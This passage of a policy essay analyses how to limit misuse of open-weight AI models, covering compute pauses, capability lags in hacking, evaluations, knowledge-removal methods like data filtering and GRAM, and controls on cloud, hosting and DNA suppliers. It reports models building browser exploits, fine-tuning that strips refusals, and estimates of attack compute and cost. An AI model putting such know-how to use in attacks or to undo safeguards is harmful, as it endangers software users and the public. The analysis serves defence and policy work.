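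Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly three times as large, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version needs 18 H100s to hold the weights, not counting working memory.

The files of its predecessor, K3, take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight, which is slightly more than this simple calculation suggests. Hugging Face users disagree in *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* about whether Moonshot published K3 at 4 bits or 16, but the file size supports 4. One user who says 4 estimates that K3 needs about 21 H100s. Three servers with eight H100s each would hold either model comfortably. The 24 chips would cost about $750,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues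 give. The same Hugging Face user thinks a cluster of 16 DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop machines, would be the most cost-effective way to run K3. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips and so has an interest in the answer, says that most teams can only realistically use K3 through a hosting company.

K3 needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, K3 chooses 16 out of 896 groups of weights, called experts, and about 104 billion weights are active at a time. Inference takes about two operations per active weight, or 2 × 10^11 per token. A single H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for about 1,900 tokens a second, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold the weights.

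To limit inference, a treaty that counts chips by how much arithmetic they can do would also have to limit their memory. The 16 H100s that the MIRI treaty allows have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which is slightly too little for K3.1 Pro. But Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them would have plenty of room.

Smaller models fit on one gaming card. Epoch AI estimates the memory they need as

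memory = weights + cache + overhead,

with 0.54 bytes per weight, about 7 gigabytes of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 gigabytes of overhead. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, in the version from July 2025, has about 31 billion weights. They take up 17 gigabytes, which makes 26 gigabytes in all. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500 when Epoch made the estimate, has 32. By the same formula, the largest model that fits on this card has about 40 billion weights, and the limit for the older RTX 4090 is about 27 billion.

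Long tasks need more memory. At 20,000 tokens the cache grows to about 16 gigabytes, and Qwen3 30B would then need 35 gigabytes in total. The holder could compress the cache, or move part of the model to the computer's ordinary memory, which would make the model run much more slowly. A criminal who can wait might accept the slower speed, though a company with customers waiting probably would not.

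### What 1 percent of the world's AI chips could run

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. A 99 percent cut, the largest Buterin considers, would leave the equivalent of more than 150,000.

The total had grown to 21.3 million by the end of 2025, according to *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026), and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that growth continued through 2026, the total is now about 40 million on the lower count and 55 million on the higher one. One percent of 40 million is 400,000.

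| Model | H100s for one copy | Copies on 150,000 H100s | Copies on 400,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights | 8 | 18,750 | 50,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 | 6,250 | about 16,700 |
| Qwen3 30B | one-third | 450,000 | 1.2 million |

A cut of 90 percent would leave ten times as many copies. Each copy can also work on many requests at once, so there could be many more AI agents than copies.

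These counts are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that its estimates for particular chips could typically be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and it includes chips that owners have received but not yet switched on. It also converts other chips into H100s by arithmetic speed, although the number of copies that fit depends on memory. These uncertainties don't change the answer much. Even if the true figure were a third of the lowest one in the table, more than 2,000 copies of K3.1 Pro could keep running.

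OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 386,000 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Cutting the world's AI computing power by 99 percent today would leave roughly as much as OpenAI had in 2024. That would be a drastic loss for an industry that serves billions of requests, but a few thousand criminals would need only a small part of what was left.

The cut would also be uneven. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a pause would stop nearly all of their compute. Customers who rent chips from these companies, or use models that they host, would have to look elsewhere and pay much more. An attacker who depends on rented chips could be priced out. But an attacker who owns three servers without a pause switch would be unaffected, as would the owner of a gaming card, which Epoch's total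 leaves out.

### From the data centre to a gaming card

Buterin's guess of five years from supercomputer to laptop looks much too long for running AI models. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open models that fit on one top gaming graphics card. It drew a trend line for each group and measured the average gap between the lines.

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
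| Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, in which users choose the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. Qwen3 30B scored 53 less than eight months later.

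Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag is probably longer for practical work. The lag is longest when measured by users' votes on LM Arena, which are harder to tune for. The measurements also assume short texts, but an agent that spends two days looking for flaws in a program has to keep track of much more.

In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model running on a single RTX 5090 gaming card to match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking. Adding the two lags gives about two years for the hacking ability of the best closed models to reach a gaming card. This estimate relies on one person's forecast, but it seems more realistic for hacking than six months,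 and it is still less than half of Buterin's five years.

Buterin's five-year guess is more plausible for training. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of three. At Epoch's rate, an ability that takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today would take a year to train on 16 H100s about four and a half years from now, and a year on a single H100 about six years from now. At the slower rate, those waits would be about seven and ten years. An H100 is much more powerful than a laptop, but chips will improve too, so five years is a reasonable guess, if perhaps a little early.

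The faster rate also shortens the time that a soft pause stays useful. Better algorithms would offset a 90 percent cut in compute in about 15 months and a 99 percent cut in about two and a half years, unless the lack of compute slowed research.

A pause would also slow the spread of AI to gaming cards, because the small models that run on them take many more powerful chips to train. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s could do this in about 80 days, but 16 would need more than 13 years. During a pause, people with gaming cards could keep running the small models they already had but would wait longer for better ones.

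### What a cut in compute would slow down

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, provides the best evidence of what an attack costs. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six recent versions of the Firefox browser, working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For all six, the model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in compute.

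At $2.50 an hour, $1,000 pays for 400 hours on an H100, or about two days on a server with eight. A 99 percent cut in the number of chips would hardly affect an attack of this size, because the remaining 150,000 would be enough for more than three million such attempts a year if they were used for nothing else.

But the researchers spent more than $100,000 in all on Firefox, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on early trials. They spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. By the same conversion, $100,000 pays for 40,000 hours on an H100. Someone who can rent 1,000 chips can use those hours in less than two days, while someone with a single server needs about seven months. By then, software companies will have fixed many of the flaws the attacker was working on.

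Compute therefore matters most to attackers who expect many failures or want to hit many targets at once. A thousand agents, each using as much compute as one attempt on Firefox, would occupy 8,000 H100s for two days. Today that would cost about $1 million. After a 99 percent cut, the same thousand agents would need 5 percent of the AI chips still running, and the attacker would have to outbid everyone else or persuade many owners to cooperate. If rental prices rose 50-fold, even a single attempt would cost $50,000.

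Without a pause, large attacks will soon be cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If hacking follows the same trend, a campaign that costs $100,000 now will cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years. Part of this fall in price comes from better chips and competition between companies, so a pause would probably slow it.

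A cut in computing power would also make it harder to give existing open models new abilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai, the company behind the model, as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Moonshot made K3.1 Pro in a similar way, using large-scale reinforcement learning on top of K3 that covered hundreds of fields, as 问舟 reports. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because the model has to attempt each task many times, and every attempt requires inference. A holder with three servers could copy the method on a small scale, perhaps for one narrow skill, but could not easily repeat Moonshot's training.

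Moonshot released K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3. At that pace, a two-year pause would hold back about six further generations of open models from Moonshot alone. The remaining 150,000 H100s could in principle complete the largest known training run in a little over three months, but they would belong to many owners in many countries, and nobody has shown that scattered chips can train a model of that size. An attacker would probably be limited to the models published before the pause.

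A pause would also deprive defenders of much of their compute. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted organisations have used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This work depends on data centres, so a pause would stop most of it, while anyone with K3.1 Pro on their own servers could keep looking for the remaining flaws. Buterin's all-or-nothing switch could not exempt the people fixing software. A pause could easily help attackers more than defenders when the danger comes mainly from models already published.

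## Can a threshold be caught and answered before the weights are public?

Cutting computing power comes too late to stop a model that people have already downloaded. A capability threshold can work earlier, because developers can test an open model while they still have the only copy and a last chance to act.

### Why passing a test is not final

A model that passes testing can still become dangerous later, because anyone with the weights can train it further, run it for longer or connect it to better tools. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, has shown how much difference further training can make. It published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both use the same base model, which is the network after it has learned to predict text but before the developer trains it for particular tasks. That later stage, called post-training, produced all of the improvement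 in the figures on Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 percent | 84.5 percent |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser) | 24.4 percent | 54.4 percent |
| ExploitGym (869 tasks, six hours each) | 39 solved | 130 solved |

The gains were largest on the two tests that require a working attack. Z.ai writes that hacking ability grew faster than it expected, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise hacking. Few holders of the weights could afford to repeat this training, but a government or another AI company could. A test that found GLM-5.2 safe in June would have shown little about what its base model could do by August.

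Holders can also get more out of a model without training it, by giving it more time or better instructions. On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks when given two hours for each and 70 when given six. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests without a prompt from Z.ai. A holder who finds a better prompt, or builds better software around the model, may have a more capable system than the testers did.

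Holders can also combine models, for example by having one plan an attack and another write the code. Regulators cannot test every combination, especially those involving models that don't exist yet. They could instead set the limit for publication well below the dangerous level. The case of GLM-5.3 suggests that this margin would have to be large. If a score can more than double in two months, the limit should be less than half the dangerous level.

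### How far open models trail closed ones

Today's closed models may give the best warning of what the next open model will be able to do. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched two closed models from February. V4-Pro was five months behind its closest match.

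The seven-month estimate comes from a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few exercises of this kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

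The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, but it is unclear whether it is still shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.3 looks closer to the frontier. It scored 54.4 percent, near the 57.2 percent CAISI measured for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from about four months earlier, although Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently.

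Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. None of these figures measures ability in biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities.

### What the warning time allows

Suppose a closed model crosses a threshold for hacking in January. If open models lag by four to seven months, one would cross it between May and August. Defenders could use the closed model in the meantime to find and repair flaws.

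The warning could be longer if the closed developer tests its model well before release and publishes the result at once. It could be much shorter if testers take two months to notice the ability, which would leave only two to five months, or if an unusually good open model reaches the same ability sooner than expected.

What models can do changes a lot in a few months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, when a closed model can complete a 10-hour task, an open model four to seven months behind can complete one that takes roughly 3.5 to 5.5 hours.

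Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but each fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users install it. GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox this way in the Epoch AI study. A long warning doesn't remove this danger, because every new fix creates it again. Companies also have to get fixes to users faster.

The first real trial of the warning time has been discouraging, because six months was enough to start repairing vulnerable software but not to finish. Mythos Preview brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, so by AISI's estimate a comparable open model was due between August and November. In October, security teams were struggling with a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the strain on these teams is a sign of the system working, because more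 people are helping with repairs, but he expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first authorised vaccines arrived that December, though most of the world waited longer. Even this exceptionally fast development took more than seven months, and it could start only once developers knew which virus to target. Developers could not identify the target from a warning that a closed model can help make viruses. In biology, the gap between closed and open models is therefore unlikely to be long enough to build a defence from nothing.

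Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on the day a closed model crossed the threshold, in January 2027, testing would begin in July 2028. By then an open model with the same ability would have been available for 11 to 14 months. Officials can act much faster with powers they already have, as in June, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of an order. The legal response to a threshold therefore needs to be in place before any model crosses it.

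### What tests of open models have found

The most useful test for an open model measures what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. It trained one version, with web access, on tasks related to making biological threats, and another on hacking challenges. Both versions remained weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. This was good evidence that publishing gpt-oss would add little danger at the time.

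The government tests of 2026 were less demanding. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, three weeks after anyone could download the model, and CAISI tested the model with its trained refusals in place. The refusals probably made little difference to the hacking tests. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused to build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks.

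Refusals matter more in biology, where they can keep testers from measuring a model's knowledge. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its results do not show whether GLM-5.2 could help an amateur make a virus.

A better test would be useful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperformed experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. It also put open models four to eight months behind in general. If the lag is similar in biology, the best open models have probably reached that level by now.

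The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 sooner, while Moonshot was still offering it only as a service. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws.

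K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimates that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, 22 runs would cost about $1,000. The simulated network has no defenders, but a real company might notice the first few failures.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private tester Irregular, also reports progress. K3 solved part of a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, though closed models were still more reliable in long operations.

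When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing the institutes' results for K3. But testing one open model reveals little about the next, and by then the K3 results were weak reassurance. GLM-5.3 had scored much higher than K3 on ExploitBench only three weeks after the institutes published, and it later broke into Firefox.

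### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If a model fails a test and its developer still wants to publish the weights, the developer could prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because people who have the weights can undo that training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They listed terms that often appear in papers on dangerous biology and searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. About 8 percent matched. The stricter version of their filter removed every match. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the matches from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless, which nearly halved the data lost at that stage. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

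The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on one of two tests of dangerous biology.

To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned these models on 305 million tokens of biology text like the text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections. Still, the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker could easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than chips. The biology collection they used was fairly harmless, and it was part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Collecting dangerous material would probably take more expertise, which may stop an amateur but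 not a government with its own biologists.

A holder can also give a filtered model the missing information. When researchers supplied the summary of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. The researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so the result shows reading comprehension rather than an ability to plan an attack. But more capable models could do more with the papers they find. Another technique, which scrambles a model's handling of dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the summaries. None of the protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

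Filtering is also a poor response to a failed test, because the developer has to do it before training begins. A developer that discovers the danger afterwards must retrain the model from the start, which can take months.

### Modules that a developer can delete

The modular training that Amodei praised in July might solve this problem. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method from AE Studio and Anthropic that adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can delete that module and publish the rest, while still offering the full model to trusted customers.

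To measure what remains after deletion, Roland and colleagues compare the model with an ordinary one that learned from everything. They calculate

compute ratio = s / S,

where S is the length of the ordinary model's training and s is the point at which it predicted text on the subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means that the deletion removed nothing. The ratio stays well above 0 even when a model has never seen the subject, because much of predicting a virology paper is ordinary English.

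The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, and it took one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering took five.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. The ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which let the unlabelled documents through. This advantage matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

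The method is still far from ready for a model like K3.1 Pro, which has 560 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiments. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective relative to ordinary models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models still contained more knowledge of the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Their simulated attack used only half a million tokens for fine-tuning, about 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know whether post-training would undo the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

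Both methods probably suit biology better than hacking. A language model can lack most details of dangerous viruses and still be useful to nearly everyone, but finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when abilities overlap this much. GLM-5.3 also gained its hacking ability by practising tasks in post-training, so removing cybersecurity papers from the earlier training might not have prevented it. This division is still useful because defenders need the most time in biology.

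### Downloaded copies and developers outside the rules

If testers discover a dangerous ability after publication, they can warn defenders, and officials can ask websites to remove the files and hosting companies to stop running the model. But private copies will keep working. Z.ai's page on Hugging Face lists 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Many of these were probably automated or repeated, but even if only one in a thousand produced a lasting copy, that would be about 410 copies. Governments would do better to start preparing when the first closed model crosses the threshold, which would give them the whole lag between closed and open models to prepare.

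Developers outside the testing rules can publish their weights whatever the test results. When the British and American institutes reported on K3, Moonshot was four days from releasing the weights, and neither institute could have ordered it to stop. They could test K3 before the weights were public only because Moonshot launched it as a service first. If a developer publishes the weights at launch, foreign testers get them at the same time as attackers.

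Z.ai applied something like a threshold to GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because it judged the model so good at hacking. During the delay, it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. This shows that a developer outside American and British rules may still see a reason to wait. But Z.ai set the threshold and chose the response itself, and it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication. Two weeks gave its partners a head start but was far too short for most software users to benefit.

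Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biology. To make that easier, Hedlin suggests that the United States develop better methods for removing dangerous abilities from open models and share them with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also wants the U.S. government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety.

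Chinese developers would probably be less willing to remove hacking skills, which customers use to find flaws in their own software. Z.ai advertises these skills and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws.

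## Protecting targets and supplies when the holder cannot be reached

A dangerous model does less harm if its targets are well defended, or if the person using it cannot get something else the attack requires. A hacker needs a computer with a usable flaw, and someone trying to start a pandemic needs biological materials as well as instructions. Defenders can work on fixing such flaws and restricting access to such materials without knowing who has the weights.

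### Making the owners of hijacked equipment pay

Vitalik Buterin suggests making people liable if an AI takes over equipment they own or operate and uses it to do something catastrophic. He thinks the idea deserves more attention. Equipment owners are more likely to have money than users of a model, and the threat of a large bill would give them a reason to secure their systems, especially computers and biological laboratories.

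Owners now often have little reason to care about security, because the harm falls on someone else. In October 2016, hackers used the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, to flood a company that helped direct internet traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach. Most owners of the cameras lost almost nothing and probably never noticed.

Suppose a clinic can spend 3,000 euros a year to cut the chance of attackers taking over its server from 2 percent to 1 percent. A takeover would cost the clinic 20,000 euros and strangers 5 million. Without liability, the precaution saves the clinic an expected 200 euros a year, so the clinic skips it. If the clinic had to pay for the strangers' losses, the precaution would save it about 50,000 euros a year. Even if the clinic had only 400,000 euros to lose, the precaution would save it 4,000 euros a year, which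 is still more than it costs.

Data-security law already works somewhat like Buterin's proposal. European law requires organisations that hold personal data to protect it with measures suited to the risk, taking account of the cost and the available technology. In 2017, hackers stole the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau that had left a known flaw unrepaired for about two months. Equifax was the victim of a crime, but it still agreed to pay at least $575 million. These laws mainly protect people whose data a company holds, while Buterin's proposal would extend the duty to strangers whom attackers harm using the company's machines.

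One objection is that the proposal punishes victims who could not have defended themselves. If the attacker in Lyon had used the hospital's computers to shut down a power grid, the hospital might be liable for the blackout on top of its own 20 million euros of losses. No software update would have helped if the attacker had exploited a flaw that nobody else knew about.

Buterin does not say whether owners would have to pay even if they had been careful. A negligence rule would answer most of the objection, because a hospital that had taken reasonable precautions would owe nothing. Strict liability makes more sense for a large cloud company or grid operator, which can look for precautions that nobody uses yet. It makes little sense for households, because if 100,000 hijacked devices caused $10 billion of harm and their owners split the bill equally, each would owe $100,000. Victims would do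 better to sue the manufacturer, as European product law sometimes allows.

The proposal also applies only when an AI takes over the equipment, which is an unnecessary weakness. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so owners would dispute the AI's involvement in every case. A rule that applied regardless of the attacker's tools would avoid this problem.

### "Armor the sheep" or "hunt down all the wolves"

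Buterin also has a political reason for preferring to protect targets. In his reply to AI 2027, he wrote that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". People who fear that a new technology could let a few individuals destroy civilisation often conclude that only a dominant power watching everyone could prevent it. Buterin thinks that watching everyone cannot work in a world without such a power, and that a strong AI could easily take over a centralised defence and use it to attack.

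Kokotajlo replied that this might be the only item on Buterin's list he disagreed with. He too would choose armour where it is available, but would decide case by case, since nobody can armour everyone against murderers. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy, even if some weaker ones are not.

The comparison with murder fits biological attacks better than hacking. A murderer usually has to be near the victim, which helps the police, while a hacker may be on another continent. Software also costs much less to protect than people's bodies, because a company can write one fix and send it to every user.

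Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a different doubt in the same discussion, before reading Buterin's essay. He asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defences.

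Since then, defenders have done better with software than Yudkowsky's question implies. Trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws before open models caught up, although they had not finished fixing them by October. His pessimism seems more justified in biology, because the US government left DNA order screening voluntary until last month.

### Cloud providers

Someone who wants to use the largest open models will probably have to rent chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro runs comfortably on 24 H100s, which cost about $750,000 to buy. Renting them at $2.50 per chip per hour costs $60 an hour, or just under $3,000 for two days. A cloud company that turned away a suspicious customer could therefore make an attack much more expensive, but it couldn't stop the customer from running a smaller model on their own gaming card.

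The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, American providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers ran similar checks, and report some transactions involving large AI models that could help hackers. In its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the AI policy database AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

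Even if the department adopted the rule, the attacker in Lyon could rent from a French company or use an American's account. Nobody has tested how many criminals the checks would stop, but the accusation that Moonshot evaded Anthropic's controls is discouraging because a criminal group could try the same with a cloud company.

**Export controls after publication.** Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing power is one candidate. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department said in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally import.

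A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this gap. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster says that data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

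The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, enough to run 31 copies of K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox used about as much compute as eight H100s provide in two days, so the rule would not affect a criminal making a few such attempts.

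A larger customer could also try to rent from several unrelated companies, because the rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work through a network, but apparently not those in separate ones. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. It might slow a Chinese laboratory that wants to train the next open model, but it is only about two weeks old, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

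Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, warn that export controls meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers of controls, including some on inference. Cloud companies could provide one such layer by checking their customers, but these checks would only cover people who need to rent computing power.

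### Websites that host weights

Most people get open models from a few large websites, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls these sites the natural place to control access after release. A site could ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model, or remove the model if testers found it dangerous.

American law does not appear to require either step. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, but a model is not illegal just because it is capable. Some supporters of open models would accept more than these laws require. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a July statement called for proportionate safeguards for hosting and for rules based on a model's abilities, users and deployment rather than on publication itself.

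Removing a model makes it harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined people can still get a copy from a friend, a foreign website or a file-sharing network.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. Within about two weeks, someone leaked them through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the model. Identity checks at the point of download therefore failed to contain it.

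Websites also have to recognise copies that people have altered and uploaded under new names. Researchers have developed ways to infer which model a copy came from, and to watermark weights so that the mark survives some changes. These methods could help a site enforce a removal without testing every new file, but they cannot find a copy on someone's own hard drive.

### Companies that make DNA to order

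A biological attacker may need physical DNA, which cannot be downloaded. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, and some laboratories now have benchtop machines that do the same. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

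*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from ARI, which campaigns for the bill, says about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses. It warns that AI could greatly increase this number. If AI does make the necessary expertise easier to get, access to materials will become a more important obstacle.

On 5 November, the US government issued a policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, says these suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last requirements should apply by about 11 October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes the purchasing deadlines have not yet passed.

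A privately funded buyer does not have to use an approved supplier. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative calls on Congress to close this gap and says the necessary text already exists. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January would direct the Commerce Secretary to make gene-synthesis companies screen all their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops broader protections.

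Many leading American firms already follow the bill's standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), so the bill would mainly affect the rest. Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told ARI's readers that the vast majority of companies are good actors but some are not. The exceptions matter because an attacker needs only one of them.

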